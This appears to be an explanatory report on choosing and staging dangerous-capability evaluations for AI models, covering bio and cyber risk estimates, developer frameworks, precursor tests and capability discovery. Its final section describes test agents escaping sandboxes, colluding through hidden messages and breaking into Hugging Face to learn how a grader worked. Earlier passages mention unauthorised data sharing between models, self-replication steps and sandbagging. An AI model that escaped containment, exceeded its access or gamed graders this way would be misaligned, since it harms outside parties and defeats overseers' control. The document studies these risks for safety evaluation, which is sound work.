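The most likely capability is therefore not always the one most worth testing. In this example, the test has value only when the capability's likelihood is between about 0.25% and 8.4%. Its value peaks at 13.7 when the likelihood is exactly 2%, where the developer has no basis for choosing whether to install the safeguards. An evaluator who ranked candidates by likelihood would test the 50% case first and learn nothing that should change the decision.

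The result depends heavily on how much the safeguards cost. If they cost 200 instead of 20, a developer facing a 50% chance could sensibly skip them after a negative result, and the test would be worth 10. Testing for a likely capability is therefore more worthwhile when the response is expensive, such as withholding a model from sale, than when it is cheap, such as adding a filter.

It also depends on the developer behaving rationally. Suppose a developer facing a 50% chance refuses to install safeguards unless a test proves they are needed. The test lowers its expected loss by 391, from 500 to 109, even though the same test would be worthless to a rational developer. But if a developer would otherwise have installed safeguards and takes a negative result as proof of safety, the test raises its expected loss from 20 to 109. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) warns about this danger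 because evaluation results feed into decisions that require a clear yes or no.

Evaluators then have to compare a test's value with its burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that an evaluation is necessary only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes developing the test as well as the computing, time and staff needed to run it. Sometimes improving a test is better than adding another. In the 5% case, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% through better elicitation would double the test's value, from 7.3 to about 14.7.

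### Asking experts about biological risk

To do these calculations for a real capability, an evaluator needs estimates of the harm and its probability. The largest survey seeking such estimates for biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalists who had done very well in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The respondents then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI.

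The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problem-solving in virology experiments. In expected deaths, that is a rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. The generalists gave similar answers. Several other advances raised the estimates by about as much, so the figures support testing for biological capabilities in general but are little help in choosing which ones to test.

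The survey was more useful for judging safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An evaluator who had scheduled tests by these forecasts would have started about five years late.

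The institute later compared forecasts with the result of the laboratory trial in which novices with AI models did no better at the core tasks than novices with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off. The surveyed groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the result is a reason not to rely only on subject experts.

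The same people disagreed widely about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. Even among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Learning the trial's result changed few people's estimates by much. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated the risk under possible results of a future trial. If 25% of novices with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If a government required new safeguards once the risk passed 0.5% (an invented figure), that fivefold uplift would change its decision, but the actual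 result would not. The trial was still worth running because nobody knew beforehand which result it would produce.

GovAI's report on lone bioterrorists estimates how a specified test result would change the annual probability of an epidemic. One such result is that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The estimate draws on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. An evaluator can use this kind of model before running a test to find out whether any plausible result would matter.

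Forecasters in this field have had large disagreements before. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) took its estimates of biological risk from an earlier tournament with 170 participants, half superforecasters and half subject experts. It treats those forecasts as the gold standard but acknowledges that the two groups disagreed substantially.

### Building a cyberattack out of numbers

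Forecasters can give a single number for a whole catastrophe without explaining how they reached it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, instead ask for the parts and calculate the total. Most of the core team works at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. Their basic formula is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

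In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If a model raises these figures to 120 groups, 12 attacks each, an 8% success rate and $250,000 per success, the expected damage nearly triples to $28.8 million, although no single figure doubles. An evaluator who tested only whether attacks succeed more often would miss much of the increase.

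Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into steps, as in the bottleneck studies, and estimated the damage without AI from incident data. They then asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

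Nobody has data linking a benchmark score to the number of active criminals, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. They approached 43 and recruited nine, who made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, could require 50 estimates from each expert, every one with a range and an explanation. This took so long that the team used language models in place of experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

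The calculations suggested that the best models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. However, the team had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which weakens this evidence. The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and tended to give ranges that were too narrow.

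In the small-company scenario, where the simulated and human experts could be compared, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies its parts, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. One of them estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently by overlooking the starting value. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants were divided over simulated experts and considered it an open question whether superforecasters could estimate a model's effect on one step of a cyberattack.

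Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think the models could help set priorities and show where new tests would reduce uncertainty most. They have had limited success with the second aim so far, because all four parts of the formula contributed about equally to the uncertainty. But they did find a gap in the tests for phishing, the scenario with the largest increase. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and the team found no suitable benchmark for that skill, so they had to infer it from tests that used puzzles and software flaws.

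The risk models leave out how defenders might respond, and they can't cover entirely new kinds of attack. They also describe AI systems that are now more than a year old. A second set of calculations, for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, gave much higher damage estimates and is probably closer to today's situation.

Other industries make decisions with numbers like these. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, mention that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. They consider limits on risk more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability score doesn't measure how much harm people will suffer. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies state how much risk they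 would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. This is a sensible compromise. An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten can still help evaluators choose between two tests if the estimated risks differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Rating factors without probabilities

Biologists faced a similar ranking problem before language models could help anyone in a laboratory. For the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a committee rated what people might do with new biological techniques. It didn't estimate probabilities. It assigned levels of concern on four factors:

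- **Usability of the technology:** how easily people can use the technique
- **Usability as a weapon:** how well the product would work in an attack
- **Requirements of actors:** what expertise and resources an attacker would need
- **Potential for mitigation:** how well others could prevent an attack or limit the damage

The committee was most concerned about recreating known disease-causing viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and using engineered microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body, according to BioCentury's *National Academies recommends defense strategies against biosynthetic weapons* (2018). Another candidate was tampering with the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. According to the Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018), the committee's concern about this was medium-high for the technology and high for mitigation. Its concern was lower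 for the other two factors because introduced microbes rarely persist and an attacker would need great expertise. The committee expected its concern to grow as scientists learned more.

The committee kept the four ratings separate, so readers could see which factor limited each danger. A single average would hide this. Suppose one capability gets concern ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 5 out of 5, with the 1 for requirements of actors because hardly anyone has the necessary expertise, and another gets 3, 4, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average (4 against 3.75), even though almost nobody can use it for now. If an AI model could supply the missing expertise, the first would become the more dangerous of the two. Evaluators could therefore look for capabilities that worry experts on every factor except the requirements of actors, and test whether a model removes that obstacle.

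The committee did not weigh the techniques' benefits, which were outside its remit. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, which revisits the 2018 work, finds that later frameworks vary greatly in the risks they assess and in how well they can balance risk against benefit. Two committees could therefore rank the same capabilities differently even if they agreed on the biology.

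### A ranking of governments' capabilities

In a pilot study from August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues combined ratings of this kind with the rules for choosing under uncertainty. They applied capabilities-based planning to AI crises, ranking what governments can do in a crisis rather than what AI models can do. A typical entry is the ability to contain a model already in use. The results don't show which dangerous capabilities to test, but parts of the method would work for that purpose.

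The team began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes/no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. If several fitted, they chose the most severe.

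They sampled in this way because a list that grows without a plan can distort everything planners derive from it. The US government had based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. If planners count how many scenarios call for a capability, one useful only against terrorists can score 12 out of 15, while one essential in all the other emergencies scores 3. Counting the scenarios equally has the same effect as giving terrorism an 80% weight, though the planners may believe they have avoided estimating probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their own list has implicit weights too. Choosing the questions in advance makes the bias easier to see but does not remove it.

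The team then rated government capabilities against the scenarios. Three yes/no ratings recorded whether a capability would be applicable, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Two three-point scales covered its effectiveness and its harmful side effects. The team kept the ratings separate, so they could apply five different decision rules without rating anything again:

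| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

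Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The team suggests that if this holds up, a government could start work on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

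The rankings are less independent than they look, because four of the five rules set the same minimum for effectiveness and so were likely to rank many of the same capabilities highly. The only rule with a higher minimum produced a noticeably different order. A stricter check would use rules that treat more of the ratings differently.

The evidence is also limited. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of recruiting a panel of experts. It presents the rankings as an illustration. Rating all 65 capabilities against the 28 scenarios would cover 1,820 pairs and could require up to 9,100 judgements from a single rater.

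Evaluators of AI models could use the sampling method almost unchanged. They could choose a few questions in advance, such as whether the attacker is skilled, whether the model acts alone and whether the victim has strong defences, and write a scenario for every combination of answers. This would stop a team of hackers from filling the list with the attacks they know best. They could also count how many scenarios depend on each model capability, then check whether the leading candidates stay near the top under several ranking rules.

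The ratings would have to change. For a government, effectiveness means how much a capability helps to end a crisis. An evaluator would need to rate how much a model's capability helps to cause one, and whether a test could change anybody's decision. Instead of the question about improvising, evaluators could ask whether they could build a test quickly once a danger became apparent. If a test takes months to build, as Zero Energy did, they may have to start before they know whether the capability will deserve a high rank.

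## Using cheap tests to decide when to run costly ones

Evaluators with a small budget can also test in stages, running a quick test for every capability on their list and expensive studies only for those with worrying results.

Suppose an evaluator must check 40 capabilities in a new model, and the model has reached a dangerous level in four of them. An automated test takes one day and an expert study takes 30, so expert studies of all 40 would take 1,200 days. If the evaluator runs the automated tests first, and they flag the four dangerous capabilities and six harmless ones, only those ten need expert studies, and the total is 40 + 10 × 30 = 340 days.

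The evaluator could save more time by requiring a higher score before flagging a capability. If the tests then flagged only three of the dangerous capabilities and one harmless one, the programme would take 160 days, but no expert would examine the fourth dangerous capability. A false alarm wastes 30 days, while a miss may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. Evaluators should therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the early stages.

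A full sequence could have four stages:

| Stage | What evaluators do | What moves a model on |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Combine scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure | A clear gain over models they have already assessed |
| Automated tests for each category | Run question sets and computer tasks in biology, hacking and so on | A score above a mark they set in advance |
| Precursor tests | Test abilities that a model must have before it can cause the harm | Success at most of the abilities that one threat requires |
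| Expert studies | Ask specialists to probe the model, or watch novices use it | Nothing further; the results go to whoever decides on safeguards |

In practice the middle two stages overlap, because developers automate many of their precursor tests.

### Triggers at two companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that stand in for a dangerous capability. For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have the capability. "Deep dives" gather further evidence through laboratory studies, expert testing or outside assessors.

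OpenAI runs the full set of scalable evaluations on every model its framework covers before deploying it. The framework covers all frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. It also covers an old model if OpenAI changes the conditions of use enough to make the earlier assessment out of date, for example by publishing the weights. It covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

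The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the scores are above the thresholds, it can recommend safeguards immediately or ask for a deep dive. The committee also considers how sound the tests are, so the scores alone don't determine its recommendation.

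Anthropic relies more on how capable a model is overall relative to the frontier. It says in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, that it may skip demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would probably not change its view of the risk. Its reports on other models fit this rule. Those for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 describe automated biology tests but have no separate section on tests run by people, whereas the Mythos 5.1 report has a long one.

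Anthropic must also explain how a "significantly more capable" model affects its previous risk report, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. These capability triggers save a lot of expert time, but Anthropic decides which models count as pushing the frontier. The triggers also work only if a model's general ability is a good guide to its dangerous abilities.

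### What failing an easy test proves

A cheap test can replace an expensive one if a model must be able to pass the first to pass the second. Karnofsky relies on this to make his "limit evals", the hardest practical tests, useful even before anyone runs them. Once a team has described a limit eval, it can design easier tests of the abilities that the eval requires. If a model fails one of these easier tests, the team has evidence that it would fail the limit eval too.

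In a biology test where a model guides an amateur through a safe stand-in for making a weapon, one prerequisite might be working out why the amateur's cells keep dying. A model that can't do this would probably get stuck, so the team doesn't need to recruit amateurs and rent a laboratory. If the model succeeds, the team learns much less, because the full task requires many other abilities.

Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being able to pass the hard test. Suppose also that models able to pass it fail the easy test 5% of the time, perhaps because of poor prompting, while models unable to pass it fail the easy test 60% of the time. If the model fails the easy test, the chance that it could pass the hard one drops from 20% to about 2%. If it passes the easy test, the chance rises only to about 37%.

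Now suppose that models improve until even those that couldn't pass the hard test pass the easy one 95% of the time. The chance that a model could pass the hard test then stays at 20% whether it passes or fails the easy one, so evaluators learn nothing from the easy test. This is why Karnofsky wants them to design the hard test early.

*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the same relationship to give early warning. It defines precursory capabilities as the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can have a more dangerous one, and calls them "but for" skills because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. Its "zoning taxonomy" arranges them on a gradient from basic abilities to "red lines", the points at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

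To self-replicate, for example, a model must obtain a copy of its own weights before it can install that copy on another machine. A model that first obtains its weights in a test is still far from spreading across the internet, but evaluators know that one obstacle is gone. Apollo wants developers to report such findings to government institutes immediately, before deployment. It also suggests that company policies use precursors as more detailed triggers, and that the Frontier Model Forum lead the first attempt at an agreed list.

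Both proposals assume that the harder ability requires the easier one. A model might reach the same result by another route, or a person might supply the ability it lacks. Models also need not acquire abilities in the fixed order that a gradient can suggest. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved a larger share of Google DeepMind's challenges in avoiding detection than of its challenges in gathering information.

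Anthropic already uses precursor tests for new biological weapons. In one, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". Designing sequences is an early step towards both enhancing a pathogen and inventing a toxin, so the result of one test can be a warning sign for several dangers.

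Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people with strong skills in biology and machine learning. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three quarters of them at both prediction and design. The model may have been capable of more. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources and recommends giving the model a larger computing budget. Underestimating a model matters especially in a precursor test, because evaluators may skip the harder test if the score is low.

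### How well general ability predicts dangerous ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of each model's general ability, and found that many safety benchmark results correlated closely with it. They worried that companies could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. More capable models also tended to know more about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. This correlation is useful for staged testing because a model's general score gives some indication of its hazardous knowledge.

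A single number hides differences between models with different strengths. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or subject knowledge each question demanded. They then estimated the level each model could handle on each scale. Comparing a question's ratings with a model's levels let them predict whether the model would answer correctly, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. Evaluators might use this method to estimate how a model would do at a dangerous task without running the test. But the questions came from ordinary benchmarks, so the study is only indirect evidence about long, practical tasks such as guiding someone through laboratory work.

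Anthropic now tracks its models on a general index, the AECI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a gain of five points roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored almost five points higher than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had earlier described its recent progress as a one-time jump, but now thinks a lasting increase in the rate of progress fits the scores better. If so, models now improve more between expert studies run at a fixed interval than they used to.

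The same company's biology results show that a model can improve generally without improving much in biology. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as more capable overall than its earlier models, but the biology experts who had tested both it and Mythos 5 rated it no more helpful, and some rated it lower. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 0.59 for Mythos 5. Only a few experts took part, so they could have missed a small improvement in biology, but there clearly wasn't a large one.

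Developers can also deliberately break the link between a model's general ability and its dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small language models. The resulting models knew much less about those threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. An evaluator who judged such a model by its general ability would overestimate what it knows about biological threats. Testing it without a search tool might also lead the evaluator to underestimate how much it could help an attacker.

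The opposite error, missing a dangerous capability because a model's general score is low, is more dangerous. A developer could train a modest model intensively on hacking or genetic data, and its general score would be a poor guide to what it could do. High general ability is therefore a good reason to test a model more, but low general ability is a poor reason to skip the automated tests for each category, which cost little.

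### How long a danger can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testing affects the delay before evaluators notice a dangerous capability. It has five main quantities:

- *y* is a level of danger, measured on a single scale.
- *yₜ* is the true level that AI systems have reached at time *t*.
- *y\** is the threshold that evaluators want to detect.
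- *r(y)* is test sensitivity, or how good the existing tests are at detecting danger at level *y*.
- *ŷ* is the evaluators' estimate, the highest level that any test has detected.

Bova and colleagues assume that evaluators can put their tests in order of severity, and that an AI system always fails tests above its true level. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. They call the average gap between the estimate and the truth its bias. From these assumptions they derive the chance that the tests have revealed that a system is past the threshold:

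P(ŷ ≥ y\*) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to yₜ

If sensitivity is the same at every level, the integral is simply the sensitivity multiplied by how far the system is past the threshold. The table uses invented values:

| Test sensitivity | Detected at 1 unit past the threshold | Detected at 2 units | Detected at 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every level | 39% | 63% | 86% |
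| 1 at every level | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 at every level | 86% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 0 for the first 2 units past the threshold, then 1 | 0% | 0% | 86% |

More sensitive tests shorten the delay between a system passing the danger threshold and evaluators noticing. Bova and colleagues measure this delay in units of AI progress instead of months. With a sensitivity of 0.5, evaluators have an even chance of noticing the danger once the system is about 1.4 units past the threshold. Raising the sensitivity to 2 reduces that distance to about 0.35 units.

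In the last row, evaluators have no tests for the levels just above the threshold, so they can't detect that a system has crossed it until the system is more than two units past it. Adding even hundreds of tests below the threshold wouldn't help, because only tests between the threshold and the system's true level affect the result.

Bova and colleagues' main result is that testing can fail in two ways. Evaluators can underestimate the danger by a growing margin, or take longer and longer to notice that AI has crossed a danger threshold. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how AI will progress and to competition between developers, which can stop people from building up good tests or acting on the results. When evaluators add tests gradually, they recommend dividing the money between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. Tests near the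 frontier let evaluators follow steady progress, and the harder ones limit how long a large jump can go unnoticed.

The recommendation is more useful than any number the theoretical model might produce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring test sensitivity accurately will usually be difficult. Real capabilities don't fit on one scale, since an AI system can be excellent at designing molecules and poor at planning an attack. Real tests also give false alarms, which the theoretical model assumes never happen.

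### When models pass the easy tests

The main objection to staged testing is that models eventually pass the cheap tests, and a sudden improvement may then go unnoticed until the next expensive one. In Anthropic's biology testing, Mythos 5.1 already passes the cheap tests. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the average expert scored 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.

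In a third automated test, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the checks run by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. This result is weak reassurance, because the automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept ones that wouldn't. Anthropic intends to stop using the test.

Anthropic therefore treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The company relied mainly on people to judge whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Biology experts gave it a median helpfulness score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold because it rarely had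 new ideas, its plans were too optimistic, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

The outside review agreed with that decision but criticised the evidence behind it. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and it disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The review also warned that studies requiring so much expert time may become impractical as models improve faster, and it called for new automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks in making a weapon.

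Anthropic faced the same decision with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. Teams using the model had 16 hours to complete a research task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants whose answers Mowshowitz quotes, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons either.

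Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that this method will detect the change in advance. His question matters because the estimated work saved rose by almost 80% while feasibility stayed low. Unless a company decides beforehand how to weigh conflicting results, it can emphasise whichever is more reassuring.

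*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers set warning levels before the final threshold and commit in advance to the margins that would trigger a stronger response. If there is only a final threshold, a developer can cite any missing ability to argue that the model hasn't crossed it. Warning levels make partial evidence enough to trigger a response, and a developer that doesn't want to respond has to explain why. For example, a company could promise to recruit more experts once a model saves ten working days and to commission an outside assessment once it saves 20. Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the first step under this hypothetical rule.

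Setting a numerical threshold in advance doesn't remove the need for judgement, but it can help outsiders see what they are disagreeing about. For example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and its report on Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Because the interval included 2, Mowshowitz could make a precise objection. By his account, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release, in documents for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold based on the progress it expected from future models.

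Warning levels help less if a model jumps past several of them between two studies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models, and biological capabilities could also change suddenly. Developers can shorten the time between tests by testing unfinished models. Anthropic tests several versions during training and looks at the trend, and OpenAI's framework provides for testing a model partway through development if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release.

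Evaluators can also prepare for a jump by keeping a few very hard tests ready, as both Karnofsky and Bova and colleagues recommend.

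## Finding capabilities nobody listed and revising the list

Even a hard test measures only a capability that somebody has already thought of. To find the others, evaluators can let experts explore a model freely, have one model explore another, study how people use models, and investigate incidents.

### Four ways of looking

In open-ended expert probing, specialists get access to a model, often before its release, and try whatever they think might be dangerous. They report examples instead of a score. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). One of them connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature and suppliers' catalogues, and the model found purchasable alternatives to a known leukaemia drug. The expert chose a harmless example, but someone could look for substitutes for a dangerous compound the same way.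 Testing the model alone would not have revealed this ability, because it came from combining the model with the tools. The method is limited because experts try what their own field has taught them to try, usually for a short time, so a chemist is unlikely to discover what happens when hundreds of copies of a model work side by side.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) automate the exploration in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model, the "scientist", proposes a task and a way to score it. Another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the first, attempts the task. After each attempt, the scientist proposes a different task. Software groups similar tasks into clusters so people can read a summary of what the subject does well and badly. With models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the method produced thousands of tasks in dozens of clusters.

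That is far more than a human team could cover, but the method can reveal an ability only if the scientist proposes a task that requires it. If one in 2,000 of its proposals would expose a dangerous ability, a run of 2,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. If the scientist never generates such a task, or refuses to write it because it sounds harmful, a longer run won't help. Short exercises also can't reveal abilities that take hours of work or the help of other agents.

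Developers can also search records of what people and models have done. Anthropic's study of banned accounts used such records and found that coordination now distinguishes high-risk attackers better than technical skill does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reviewed millions of its own training and test runs, including the models' written reasoning. In one training run, it found that models had communicated without permission at a fairly steady rate, but that serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI found this pattern only after an incident gave it a reason to look. Searching records also can't uncover an ability that nobody has tried to use, and developers have no records from people who download a model and run it themselves.

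Incident reports start from a harm or near miss and work back towards the cause. One entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), records that an AI agent exploited flaws in a company's data processing and gained access to internal data. It doesn't identify whose agent it was or why it attacked. Investigators needed the developer's internal records to find out, and the public often has to rely on the developer to share them. Incident reports also miss any harm that nobody notices, and the first report of an engineered pandemic would come too late.

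### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

In December 2023 OpenAI wrote in the first version of its Preparedness Framework that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to look continuously for missing ones and created a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that it had not yet identified. The Preparedness team was to watch for such risks, argue for their inclusion, and report every month to the company's leaders and board. Any team could propose a change to the framework, but it had to summarise the evidence for and against it.

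The April 2025 version has no such workstream. OpenAI's list of 12 key changes includes a lower priority for safety drills but does not mention ending the search. The nearest replacements are a general risk assessment, which draws on internal research and outside advice, and the second tier of research categories. The second tier is useful, but it contains only categories people had already thought of, such as sandbagging. OpenAI may have continued the search under another name, but outsiders no longer have a specific commitment to hold the company to.

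The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The Hugging Face incident

That July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its products. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. Some agents found an unknown flaw in shared software and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and said they had been trying to obtain the test's solutions.

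METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, suggests a somewhat different motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They had worked out how to produce the answers but believed, apparently wrongly, that the grader would check how they had obtained them. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some details may be wrong.

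Evaluators could have failed to plan for the capability, the combination of capabilities or the setting:

| Part of the incident | Who had planned for it |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | OpenAI had tracked hacking since 2023 and was testing for it at the time |
| Hacking combined with long unsupervised work | OpenAI had described the danger in its 2025 framework |
| Many agents cooperating without permission | Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for collusion; OpenAI had no separate category for it |
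| An attack on outsiders that begins inside a capability test | OpenAI relied mainly on its sandboxes |

The capability itself was the least surprising part of the break-in. On 16 July, before anyone had identified the source, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the break-in matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the combination. It warned in 2025 that a model that could both hack and act for long periods without direction might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It was less prepared for cooperation between agents. In its technical report, OpenAI blames an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistence, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model,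 and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

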